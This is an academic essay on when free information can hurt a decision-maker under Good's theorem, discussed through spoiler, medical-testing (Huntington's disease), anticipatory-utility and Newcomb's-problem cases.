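The crime novel case clearly violates the assumption that learning doesn't change the value of any act in any state. Schwarz argues that it also violates the assumption that the things one might learn form a partition. To show this, he takes the states to be hypotheses about what each act would bring about. One such hypothesis, S₁, is that reading the novel would be a great pleasure and reading the biography a moderate one.

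Suppose the reader is 95% sure that she won't look at the summary, and certain that she would love the novel if she didn't. Her credence in S₁ is then 0.95. It is also 0.95 conditional on the butler's being the villain, because her enjoyment doesn't depend on who did it. But if she reads the summary, her confidence that the novel would delight her drops to 0. Reading it therefore doesn't amount to conditionalising on "the butler did it", which would have left her confidence unchanged.

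She has missed that learning the plot also means learning that she knows it, and this second fact ruins the book. To describe the change as conditionalising, we have to use the fuller propositions "the butler did it and I believe that he did" and "the heiress did it and I believe that she did". These are incompatible with each other, but they no longer cover every possibility, because they leave out the case where she never finds out, which she currently considers 95% likely. Good's proof relies on the present value of an act being the average of its values after each thing one might learn. That fails here because her credence in S₁ is currently 0.95, but it is 0 conditional on either of the fuller propositions, so the average is also 0.

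If we suppose that she reads the summary, one of the two fuller propositions must be true, so they form a partition again. But on that supposition S₁ is already false, so the calculation no longer includes the pleasure she would have had by not looking. Schwarz also objects that Good's proof uses a shortcut formula for the value of learning first, which doesn't follow from the decision theory the proof starts from. He rebuilds the proof by valuing looking on the supposition that she looks, and not looking on the supposition that she doesn't. The new proof still assumes a partition, among other things, and it needs two further conditions to show that looking is at least as good as not looking. The first is that her choices don't affect how likely each answer is. The second is, roughly, that whichever answer is true, an act is as likely to yield a given amount of utility if she has found out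 the answer as if she hasn't. The crime novel meets the first condition because the summary has no influence on who the villain is. It violates the second because, when the butler is guilty, reading the novel yields 10 if she hasn't found out and 3 if she has.

Schwarz's diagnosis and that of Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld are compatible. If the states specify only who the villain is, the reader learns by conditionalising on one cell of a partition, and the loss appears as a change in her utilities. If the states specify what reading each book would be like, her utilities stay fixed and the loss appears in her credences, which change in a way that conditionalising on the plot can't reproduce. A different assumption therefore fails under each description.

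Schwarz adds that in realistic cases, not just the crime novel, the answers never form a partition, because whenever someone learns an answer, she also learns that she has learned it. That is right, but it usually makes no difference. When the bettor on Red Rum hears the tipster's forecast, she also learns that she has heard it, but that has no bearing on the race or on what a winning bet pays, so she can leave it out and get the same expected utilities. It matters only if her knowing is connected with something she cares about, as it is for the reader of the crime novel.

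### Are they different acts?

One of Schwarz's readers replied that the example compares two different acts. Someone who reads the novel without knowing the plot has the pleasure of discovering it, and someone who already knows the plot doesn't. Schwarz's reader argued that the summary would do no harm if the two experiences were the same.

Suppose we accept this and list "read the novel unspoiled" and "read the novel spoiled" separately. Each act then has a single utility, 10 or 3, and the assumption that learning doesn't change the value of any act holds again. But Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later from the same set of acts. Before reading the summary, the reader can choose between the unspoiled novel and the biography, but afterwards she can choose only between the spoiled novel and the biography. Reading the summary removes her best option, so the information isn't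 free and the theorem, though still true, doesn't apply to her.

Bradley and Steele reach the same conclusion without splitting the act. They say that being told the end of a novel is not really free "if it is properly modelled", because the knowledge directly changes the utility of the outcomes.

Once the reader has seen the summary, she can no longer read the book unspoiled, however hard she tries. She has lost an option in the ordinary sense, so counting spoiled and unspoiled reading as different acts isn't just a trick to protect the theorem, even though she turns the same pages of the same book in both cases.

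The restricted theorem amounts to more than the claim that harmless information does no harm, as an example from Bradley and Steele shows. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to select an urn and then draw a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the toss, black is 50% likely and the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

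The agent can find out which urn the coin selected before she decides whether to bet. Suppose she has *imprecise* credences, which means that a set of probabilities represents her opinion instead of a single number. Once she knows the urn, her probability for black widens to the full range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. If she follows gamma-maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest, she turns the bet down and gets 0. Looking ahead, she would pay anything less than 1 not to find out which urn it is, even though the information is free in the strict sense that knowing the urn has no effect on what any marble pays her.

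Good's theorem rules this out for an agent who has precise credences, conditionalises and maximises expected utility, so the theorem is not trivial even under the strict definition. Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. They favour a more permissive rule for agents with imprecise credences, which excludes an option only if some alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the agent's set. They prove that this rule sometimes allows an agent to pay for ignorance but never requires her to.

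With this restriction, the theorem is no longer useful as general advice. Nobody can cite Good to persuade the theatregoer that she has nothing to fear from the driver, because the theorem applies to her only if she doesn't mind knowing, and that is the point in dispute.

### Whether redescription can excuse anything

If an analyst may split one outcome into two whenever an agent's choices look odd, it is hard to see how any choice could be irrational. The philosopher John Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example, as told by Mamou (2018) in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, is a man called Maurice, who chooses to stay at home rather than go to Rome. He also prefers Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences run in a circle, which breaks the rule of transitivity, that someone who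 prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should prefer *a* to *c*.

Maurice explains that staying at home makes him look like a coward when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If we count these as two outcomes, the circle becomes a line, from best to worst:

home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

Broome calls this difficulty the emptiness problem. Since we can always make circular preferences transitive by dividing outcomes more finely, the transitivity requirement no longer rules anything out. The same problem threatens Good's theorem. If the bettor on Red Rum pays a dollar not to hear a useful tip, we could say that she values winning without help, and then her choice would no longer be evidence of a mistake.

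Broome suggests two remedies. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could distinguish outcomes however we like, but require the agent to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Both remedies can accommodate the crime novel, since suspense is a good reason to prefer one reading to another. But both need a standard for which preferences are rational. Followers of Hume, who hold that any consistent preferences are acceptable, can't supply one.

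The philosopher James Dreier tried to answer Broome without such a standard, by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference. Maurice passes if he would rather stay at home after being offered Rome than go mountaineering. Mamou objects that someone could have the same circular preferences for another reason, such as feeling homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home, and fail Dreier's test without seeming any less rational. She could also pass it by coincidence, because of a preference unrelated to the circle. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that finding this description requires a separate theory. He cites Savage's requirement that the description of a state leave out no relevant aspect. By that standard, a table that ignored the reader's knowledge of the plot was incomplete.

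The reader's case is also easier to check than Maurice's. Nobody can ask Maurice to choose between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome as the only alternative, because the choice itself would offer him mountaineering. But we can offer the reader a mystery whose ending she knows and a comparable one whose ending she doesn't, and see which she takes. If she wants suspense, she should also not mind hearing the villain's name after she has finished the book, or hearing it for a book she doesn't intend to read.

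Commitment gives another check on whether an agent dislikes knowing itself. Neth's Ann refuses to see the first coin toss because she might then bet foolishly. If she could commit to making no bet, looking would do her no harm. The agent with the urns could likewise commit to the bet and then learn which urn it was. Commitment doesn't help the reader. If she commits to reading the novel and then sees the summary, she gets 3, which is worse than the 6 she would have got by staying free to switch. The same check works on the bettor who says she values winning without help. If she stops minding the tip once she has placed her bet and can't withdraw it, her objection wasn't a dislike of knowing, and redescribing her outcomes won't justify the dollar she paid.

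## The medical test and the effect of hope and dread

A patient deciding whether to take a genetic test would be glad to hear that she is healthy and would hate to hear that she is ill, whereas a spoiler ruins a crime novel whoever the villain is. Whether the test is worth taking depends on how she feels at each level of confidence that she is ill, and on what she could do about a bad result.

### How economists put beliefs into utility

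*Anticipatory utility* is the pleasure or pain that a person feels now from her beliefs about the future. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, find detailed accounts of it in Bentham, Hume and other early writers. They list George Loewenstein's 1987 work among the research on the border of psychology and economics that revived the subject. Eliaz and Spiegler (2004), in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, think that George Akerlof and William Dickens were probably the first economists to model it formally, in 1982. In that model, workers take dangerous jobs, then persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and may therefore skip protective equipment.

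In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published a more general, two-period model. The agent's utility in the first period depends on what happens to her then and on the probabilities she assigns to outcomes in the second. Botond Kőszegi applied the same idea to patients in 2003. *Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, describes his model's predictions. A bad diagnosis helps the patient by allowing treatment but hurts her by ending her belief that she is well. She is therefore less likely to seek a diagnosis when the possible disease is more serious, and has no reason to avoid one when the disease is perfectly treatable. These models are narrower than the theatregoer's utility function, which could depend on anything she knew, because here beliefs affect utility only through the probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes.

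### Why a test can be unwelcome in itself

Let *q* be the patient's credence that she is healthy, and *f*(*q*) the utility she feels from having that credence. Suppose for now that no treatment exists, so that the test can affect only her feelings. Her present credence is *p*. The test has possible results R₁, R₂ and so on, and after each of them she conditionalises, which gives her a new credence q₁, q₂ and so on. It follows from the definition of conditional credence that

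Cr(R₁) × q₁ + Cr(R₂) × q₂ + … = *p*.

Her expected credence after the test therefore equals her current credence, so she can't expect the test to make her more or less hopeful, only to move her away from *p* in one direction or the other.

The test is worth Cr(R₁) × *f*(q₁) + Cr(R₂) × *f*(q₂) + … in felt utility, and staying ignorant is worth *f*(*p*). By Jensen's inequality, which is larger depends on the curvature of *f*. If *f* is *concave*, so that each further gain in confidence adds less to her well-being, the average of *f* over the possible results is at most *f*(*p*), and she is better off not knowing. If *f* is *convex*, so that each further gain adds more, she is better off taking the test even though it changes nothing else. If *f* is a straight line, she doesn't mind either way. Eliaz and Spiegler compare her attitude to the test with attitudes to gambling. Her present credence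 is like her wealth, and the test is like a fair bet with it, which people turn down if their utility is concave in wealth.

Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that she is healthy. She can take a perfect test, or a cheaper one that gives the right answer 80% of the time and leaves her with a credence of 0.8 or 0.2 that she is healthy. The table shows what each option is worth to three patients.

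| Felt utility | No test | 80% accurate test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*q* (concave) | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.5 |
| *q* (straight line) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *q*² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

For the patient with the square-root function, good news raises felt utility from 0.707 to 1, a gain of 0.293, and bad news lowers it to 0, a loss of 0.707. The two are equally likely, so a perfect test lowers her felt utility by 0.207 on average, compared with only 0.036 for the less accurate test.

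Now suppose that a bad result would let her have a treatment worth *b*, which she can't have without the test. The perfect test is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *b*, and she should take it if this is more than 0.707. This requires *b* to be more than about 0.41, so treatment has to make up about 41% of the difference between knowing that she is ill and knowing that she is healthy. If her starting credence that she is healthy is *p*, the treatment has to be worth more than √*p*/(1 + √*p*), which is 0.24 when she is 10% confident and 0.49 when she is 90% confident.

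Good's theorem corresponds to the convex case. If an agent has no feelings about her own credences, the value of a credence is the expected utility of the best act given that credence. Each act's expected utility is a straight line in *q*, and the maximum of several straight lines is convex (or straight). The patient's overall attitude depends on whether this convexity outweighs any concavity in her feelings.

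### What these models cannot explain

Eliaz and Spiegler prove that if the agent updates by conditionalising, the models just described don't capture people's seemingly natural tendency to seek out sources likely to confirm what they want to believe.

Their first result is that an agent's choices between tests can't reveal which state she hopes for. Suppose we subtract 2*q* from the square-root patient's felt utility. The new function, √*q* − 2*q*, is 0 when a patient is certain that she is ill and −1 when she is certain that she is healthy, so a patient with this function would rather be certain that she is ill. But the expected value of *q* is *p* whatever test she takes, so the subtraction lowers the value of every option by 2*p*. With a prior of 0.5, ignorance is now worth −0.293 and the perfect test −0.5, so ignorance is still better by 0.207. The two patients make the same choices between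 tests at every prior, though the first hopes she is healthy and the second hopes she is ill.

Eliaz and Spiegler's second result is about people whose attitude to information changes with their confidence. One of their examples is a patient who wants more accurate tests when she is fairly sure she is healthy but avoids them when she is fairly sure she is ill. Another is a manager who asks for advice only when he is confident that it won't change his mind. Neither fits the model. Subtracting a straight line from *f* doesn't change any choice, so we can set *f*(0) and *f*(1) to 0. A perfect test is then worth 0 at every prior. Suppose that the patient, when nearly certain she is healthy, likes the perfect test at least as much as any other. Another possible test would either confirm that she is healthy or lower her credence to some value *x*. Since she doesn't prefer that test, *f*(*x*) can't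 be above 0. The same argument works for every *x*, so *f* is never above 0. She must therefore like the perfect test at least as much as any other at every prior, including when she is fairly sure she is ill.

Eliaz and Spiegler's proof rules out a patient who wants the *most accurate* test available when she is optimistic and no test when she is pessimistic. In their review, Golman and colleagues read the result more broadly, as meaning that an agent's dislike of information can't depend on her prior beliefs. But the model allows a patient who takes a perfect test when she is optimistic and refuses it when she is pessimistic. Let felt utility be ½ + ½(2*q* − 1)³, which rises from 0 to 1 and is concave below one half and convex above it. At a prior of 0.8, ignorance is worth 0.608 and a perfect test 0.8, so she takes the test. At a prior of 0.2, ignorance is worth 0.392 and the test 0.2,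 so she refuses it. This is consistent with the proof because at 0.8 she would prefer a less accurate test, one that catches every case of the disease but also gives a false alarm to one healthy person in sixteen. A bad result would then leave her with a credence of 0.2 instead of 0, and the test is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.392 = 0.848.

Their third result concerns biased sources. A reader who thinks the left is probably correct about some question might prefer a newspaper with a slight left-wing bias to an objective one, and an objective one to a newspaper with a slight right-wing bias. If she has these preferences whenever she favours the left, no felt utility function can represent them. Again set *f*(0) = *f*(1) = 0, where *q* is now her credence that the left is correct. A left-wing story in the left-wing paper raises her credence but leaves some doubt, so if she prefers that paper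 to the objective one, *f* must be above 0 at high credences. A right-wing story in the right-wing paper lowers her credence, but if she began nearly certain, it is still high. Since she prefers the objective paper to this one, *f* must also be below 0 at high credences, which is a contradiction.

Eliaz and Spiegler consider three ways of changing the model: give up expected utility, let utility depend on the agent's prior as well as her new credence, or drop the assumption that she conditionalises. They favour the third, and object to the second because no choice can reveal how utility depends on the prior, since nobody chooses which prior to start with. They add that today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so the same problem arises one step earlier.

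### Attention and information gaps

In 2018, Russell Golman and George Loewenstein proposed an alternative that keeps both conditionalising and expected utility. In their theory, a belief affects how someone feels only to the extent that she pays attention to it. An *information gap* is a question she is aware of but can't answer with certainty. Her attention to it depends on three things: how much her utility depends on the answer (its *importance*), how strongly the context brings it to mind (its *salience*), and how much new information changes her beliefs (*surprise*).

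A simplified version shows how this accounts for the patient who is keen to be tested when optimistic and reluctant when pessimistic. Suppose her felt utility is her attention multiplied by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is her credence that she is healthy. Her felt utility is then positive if she thinks she is probably healthy and negative if she thinks she is probably ill. Her attention is 1 before a test, and any result doubles it by making her think about her health more. If her prior is *p*, ignorance is worth 2*p* − 1. The test is worth 2 × (2*p* − 1) on average, because her attention doubles while her expected credence is still *p*. Testing therefore adds 2*p* − 1, which is a gain of 0.6 if her prior is 0.8 and a loss of 0.6 if it is 0.2.

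In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues explain an agent's desire for information by its usefulness for decisions, her curiosity, and her wish to think about pleasant things instead of unpleasant ones. They tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 participants, who could find out the answer to a riddle or their own test score, neither of which was useful for any decision. People were keener to find out when the researchers made the question more important, or when it had come up more recently. In the experiment that varied what score people could expect, those expecting good news wanted their results more.

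The agent's prior affects her utility through her attention, because the theory measures surprise by comparing a new belief with the old one. That makes it a version of the approach that Eliaz and Spiegler rejected as untestable. But an experimenter can manipulate attention directly, as these experiments did by varying importance and timing, so choices between tests aren't the only evidence. It is unclear whether attention matters as much when the news is about a fatal disease as when it is about a riddle.

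### Choosing one's own beliefs

Brunnermeier and Parker drop the assumption that people start from accurate probabilities. In their theory of *optimal expectations*, an agent holds the beliefs that make her life go best on average, counting both what she feels in advance and what eventually happens to her. She then acts on those beliefs as if they were true. Believing she will be rich makes her happier today but also leads her to save too little.

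A little optimism nearly always makes an agent better off. Accurate beliefs lead her to the best decisions available, so a slight overestimate of her chances makes her decisions only very slightly worse, while her anticipatory utility rises in proportion to the error. Suppose that overestimating her chances by ε adds ε to her anticipatory utility and lowers her utility from decisions by 5ε². The best error is then 0.1, where she gains 0.1 from anticipation and loses 0.05 from worse decisions. Errors should be smaller where decisions matter more. Brunnermeier and Parker also limit what an agent can believe. She may convince herself that her lottery ticket will win, but not that she will win without a ticket. They regard the process as unconscious, so she doesn't know that her beliefs are biased.

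Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, add a medical test to this theory. Without the test, the patient can believe that she is healthy. With it, she can't. Let *r* be her real risk of having the disease, and let being healthy be worth 1 and being ill 0, provided that she has planned her life accordingly. Having the wrong plans costs her *L*, and anticipation counts for δ times as much as what actually happens. If she doesn't take the test and believes that she is certainly healthy, she gets δ from anticipation and (1 − *r*) − *rL* from what follows. If she takes it, she can expect δ(1 − *r*) from anticipation and 1 − *r* from what follows. The test is therefore worth

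*r*(*L* − δ),

minus whatever it costs in money and trouble. If δ is at least as large as *L*, she never takes it.

With *L* at 0.9, δ at 0.8 and a risk of 50%, the test is worth 0.05. It would be worth 0.45 to someone who felt no anticipation, so a small fee or a long drive could deter her without deterring that person. At a risk of 90% the test is worth 0.09, so she becomes more willing to take it as her risk rises. On these figures, she keeps believing she is healthy, and living accordingly, until her real risk passes 92%.

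Oddly, the patient in the model weighs the test using her real risk and then believes that her risk is zero. Oster and colleagues say that "choosing" a belief needn't describe what happens in her mind, since she might ignore symptoms that contradict it.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements, psychiatric disturbances and a decline in mental ability. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about twenty years later. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and everyone with the gene eventually becomes ill. Since 1993 people have been able to find out for certain from a blood test whether they carry it. There is no cure, but knowing the result would still help someone decide when to retire or whether to have children.

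Oster and colleagues used a study that followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada from 1999 to 2010. None had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, participants reported how likely they thought they were to carry the gene, and a clinician examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the findings.

Over the ten years, about 7% of participants took the test, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs. Untested participants were too optimistic. As their real probability of carrying the gene rose towards 100%, the average probability they reported rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. People whose signs made the clinician at least 99% confident that they had the disease put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance.

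Untested people's behaviour was even more optimistic than their answers. People who were sure they carried the gene differed from those who were sure they didn't in five of the eight life events tracked: pregnancy, divorce, retirement, major financial changes and changes in recreation. Averaged over these five, the chance of reporting an event in a given year was about 10 percentage points higher for known carriers. Untested people behaved like known non-carriers. Even those with a real risk above 90% were only 2 points above the non-carriers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Retirement was a partial exception, with the high-risk group 3 points above the non-carriers and known carriers 6 points above them.

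The optimal expectations model fits these results better than a model without anticipation does, but not perfectly. The simple version predicts that untested people will believe their risk is zero, but on average they put it near one half. Some of them may not have noticed signs that a trained clinician could see. Oster and colleagues adjusted their estimates for this, and the gap remained. The disease can also impair thinking, but people with only mild signs failed to update too, and the researchers see little reason why confusion would consistently lower their answers.

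People who had avoided the test were often willing to take it once they had no doubt left. Of the participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30% had taken it. In a second dataset, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms then took the test to confirm the diagnosis. By that stage they have no hope to lose from the result, but it may still be useful as proof for a disability claim. The model explains these late tests only if we assume some benefit of this kind.

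### Telling dread apart from other reasons

A low testing rate doesn't by itself show that people dread the result. They might find the test too expensive, worry about losing their insurance, or fear what others would think. Golman and colleagues' review counts someone as *actively* avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would avoid it even if it were free.

Cost explains little of why people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the test. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and consultations may double that. Only 20% of participants called the expense an important reason for not taking the test, and 8% cited the time it takes, while 60% said that they preferred to live with uncertainty. Insurance worries are a more plausible reason, since many Americans pay for the test themselves to keep the result private. But Canadians have national health care and disability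 cover, and their rate of testing before symptoms was only slightly higher, at about 7% versus 5% in the United States. The two countries may differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

The optimistic beliefs are better evidence of anticipatory utility than test avoidance is, because someone who avoids a test only because of its price or its effect on her insurance has no reason to misjudge her own risk. Price also wouldn't explain why she lives as though she were healthy. Without anticipatory utility, untested people at 90% risk would behave like non-carriers only if planning for illness and turning out healthy were at least nine times as bad as planning for health and turning out ill. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether, if they couldn't have children or retire at the ideal age, they would rather do so too early or too late. For children, 57%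 chose too early, and for retirement, 50% did. These answers show no sign of a strong asymmetry, though the survey measured only which mistake people preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

Other studies remove the cost of information, or pay people to accept it. In one experiment described in the review, participants could learn whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their HSV-1 result, and 16% did so for HSV-2, which most participants considered more serious. Everyone who avoided the HSV-1 result also avoided the HSV-2 result. This fits Kőszegi's prediction that people are more reluctant to learn about worse conditions, and price can't explain it. But the difference could reflect dread or shame, because HSV-2 is the one that participants saw as a serious sexually transmitted disease. Stigma could also explain why 20% of the people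 in Rebecca Thornton's study in Malawi didn't collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to.

The reasons people give for not collecting their test results suggest that dread is only part of the explanation. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had been tested never went back for their results. Of those who didn't go back, 23% said they were afraid to hear the results. That is about 4% of everyone tested, although some people may not have admitted to being afraid.

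In a laboratory study by David Eil and Justin Rao, people avoided information about themselves even though medical costs, insurance and the reactions of others were unlikely to be the reason. Participants took an IQ test or had strangers rate their looks, then received some preliminary feedback in private. Those whose feedback was worse than they had expected were less likely to ask for the full results, and some paid to avoid them. Investors similarly look at their portfolios less when the market is down. When it is up, they are more likely to log in several times over a weekend, although the market is closed and they can't learn anything new from the later visits. A theory based only on beliefs can't explain those extra visits, but the theory based on attention can, because looking again lets investors dwell on a pleasant belief.

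The evidence is mixed on whether people avoid information more when they expect the worst. In a study the review cites, women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or disappearing. But the people at risk of Huntington's disease were more likely to take the test as their signs increased. The availability of treatment can't explain the difference, since breast cancer is the treatable disease of the two. Eliaz and Spiegler's pessimistic patient who avoids tests therefore resembles some real patients but not others.

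Concave feelings can't be universal either. People sometimes pay for information they can't use, and Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, found that the same people wanted news delivered differently in different situations. Each of the 125 students in their study picked one of three boxes, of which either one or two contained $10. A student could have her own box opened first and learn the result at once, or have the other two opened first, a minute apart. With one prize, opening the first of the other boxes either showed that she had lost or raised her chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2, and most students chose to have the other boxes opened first. With two prizes, it either showed that she had won or lowered her chance from 2/3 to 1/2, and students were more inclined to find out at once.

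The model with a single function *f* can't explain this. In both cases, waiting is better exactly when *f*(½) is greater than the average of *f*(0) and *f*(1), so a participant should make the same choice each time. Gul and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to the best and worst moments along the way. The experiment, with $10 at stake and a two-minute wait, probably has more to do with suspense than with dread, but it is another reason to doubt that the curvature of one function determines how people feel about news.

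### Inferring feelings about beliefs from choices

We can't tell how patients feel about their beliefs just by observing which tests they take, because two patients with opposite hopes can choose the same tests. In *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, Salonia (2025) proposes observing choices between *contingent menus*, which specify the options an agent will have later, depending on how the world turns out. For example, an investor who opens a banking app and sees a high balance learns something about the market and can also withdraw more money. Someone choosing between such menus reveals what she wants to know and what she wants to be able to do once she knows it.

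Salonia's agent expects to distort bad news when it arrives. She maximises a weighted average of two expected utilities, one calculated from the credences she would get by conditionalising and the other from the credences she would like to have. The theory relies mainly on two axioms. One restricts the usual independence axiom of expected utility to menus from which she would learn the same thing about the world. The other requires that she feel no temptation when a menu contains an option that is best by both sets of credences. If her choices violate any of the axioms, the theory is false of her. If they satisfy all of them, they determine her prior, her feelings about outcomes and beliefs, her distorted credences, and the weight she gives those credences. This is possible because distorted credences, unlike conditionalised ones, needn't average out to the prior.

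Salonia outlines an experiment for charitable giving that would also work for a medical test. A patient could refuse the test, take it and then decide on treatment, or commit to a treatment for each possible result before taking it. If she will take the test only with the commitment, she wants the information but expects that she would otherwise explain away a bad result. If she refuses it even with the commitment, she objects to the news itself, assuming the test is free and the result private. The method requires her to foresee her own distortions, which Brunnermeier and Parker's agents can't do because they don't know their beliefs are biased.

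## Looking into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem

Unlike a patient who dreads a diagnosis, the agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about money, not about what she will know. Yet if she follows EDT, she would pay a large sum to avoid learning a fact about the boxes.

Suppose the agent may look inside box B for free before choosing. The predictor knew she would get this offer, took it into account, and is still right 99% of the time about whether she will take one box or two. Skyrms used a case of this kind to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT.

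If she looks and sees a million, both boxes together give her $1,001,000 and box B alone gives her $1,000,000. If she sees nothing, both boxes give her $1,000 and box B alone gives her $0. Because she can see the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both boxes whatever she sees. She can work this out before looking, and so could the predictor. Looking is therefore a sign that box B is empty, and she can expect only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 from looking. If she doesn't look, she takes box B alone and expects $990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 not to look. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, assumes a predictor who is right 90% of the time and gets $799,000.

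A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she wouldn't pay to look or to avoid looking. But she leaves with about $11,000 on average, so a follower of EDT who pays a moderate fee to avoid looking still ends up far richer.

Looking into box B hurts a follower of EDT only through the choice she will make afterwards. Unlike the reader of the crime novel, she does not mind the knowledge itself, so she could look without any loss if she bound herself in advance to taking only box B and the predictor knew it.

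### The assumption that fails

Good's proof assumes that choosing to learn doesn't change the states. Looking doesn't add money to box B or remove any, so in the causal sense the assumption holds. But EDT weights each state by how likely it is given what the agent does, so the proof needs more than that. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* states the requirement for EDT as follows, for every answer and every act A:

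Cr(answer | she doesn't look and does A) = Cr(answer | she looks).

Here, the credence that box B is empty is 0.01 if she takes it unseen and 0.99 if she looks.

Good's formula for the value of learning first makes the failure easy to miss, because it uses the agent's present credences. Suppose she is confident that she won't look and will take only box B, so her credence that the box is full is 0.99. The formula then gives looking a value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than not looking. This is far too high, because the formula assumes that she looks and then takes both boxes, but still uses the credence she has because she expects not to look.

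A similar condition appears when an agent makes something happen in order to learn from it. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, points out that the theorem covers learning how a coin landed on its last toss, but not having someone toss it again. The new toss creates a result that wouldn't otherwise exist, and Pruss holds that in an indeterministic world there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. An experiment can also do harm. For example, someone who is going to bet that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol may do better not to start the engine to read the gauge, because running the engine burns petrol.

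Pruss therefore separates performing an experiment from learning its result, and adds three conditions. First, performing the experiment without learning the result must not change what any bet is worth. Second, given any result, learning it must not change what any bet is worth. Third, each result must be equally likely whether or not the agent learns it. Good's theorem then shows that performing the experiment and learning the result is at least as good as performing it without learning the result, which is exactly as good as doing nothing. Looking into box B violates the third condition, and Pruss sets Newcomb-like cases aside.

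His remaining worry is about experiments that nobody can perform without learning the result, as might be true in quantum mechanics if observation itself collapses the wavefunction. The argument's middle option doesn't exist for such experiments, and he doesn't know how to state the conditions without it. He would bet that the problem is merely technical, but he isn't sure.

### Rain and Middle Knowledge

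Skyrms tried to make Good's theorem hold for CDT. He defines a state as everything already settled that affects what the agent's acts would bring about. He requires that, given the act and the state, the information affects neither how good each consequence is nor how likely it is, so she can learn from it only which state she is in. Looking into box B meets both requirements, since taking both boxes when box B contains $1 million yields $1,001,000 whether or not she has seen the money.

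Schwarz finds the argument hand-wavy and gives two cases that he thinks suggest it is fallacious. In one, called Rain, the agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If the predictor expected her not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She is 50% confident that the predictor expected her to look.

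A follower of CDT keeps that figure fixed when she compares looking with not looking, because neither would change the prediction. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw her looking and will take the black box, which by her present credences is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. So she should pay anything less than 50 cents not to find out about the weather.

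Her credences shift because she also learns that she has looked, not because of what she learns about the weather. Schwarz says that the case violates a causal version of the condition for EDT, namely that her choice has no causal effect on the probability of any answer. This is right only if the answer is "it is raining and I looked", since looking has no effect on the rain. If the answer is just "it is raining", the case meets both of Skyrms's requirements and looking still does harm. His repair therefore needs the further assumption that the agent learns nothing relevant to the states beyond the answer itself. With that assumption, Rain is not a counterexample to the theorem, but the theorem no longer covers every case in which a predictor has foreseen whether she would look.

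The other case, Middle Knowledge, has no such side effect. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence in favour of either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the dollar went hands the agent a note about which box it is in, and she is 90% confident that the note is true. If she doesn't read it, she takes a box and gets $1. If she reads it, she takes the box it names and expects 90 cents, so she should pay up to 10 cents not to read it.

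An agent may be unable to ignore the note, because she would have to take the box she would have taken without it, and she may have no idea which one that is. Good's theorem seems obvious only because we assume that an agent can always ignore what she learns.

Schwarz traces the failure to an assumption in his reconstruction of the proof, that deciding now is worth as much as the best act available now. Before she picks, the agent thinks each box is 50% likely to hold the dollar, so CDT values each at 50 cents. But deciding without the note is worth $1 to her, because the psychologist has put the dollar in the box she will choose. Reading the note is worth 90 cents, which is more than the value of either box but less than the value of deciding without the note.

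### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a replacement for the advice to look before you leap. Their principle, *Conditionality*, is that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can freely do so, even if she never learns the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to bet on heads if it rains tomorrow and on tails if it doesn't. She could also program it to bet on heads whatever the weather, so she keeps every option she had before.

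That is essentially the whole proof, since the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets. The proof requires only that numbers can represent the agent's preferences, so people who reject expected utility theory can accept it.

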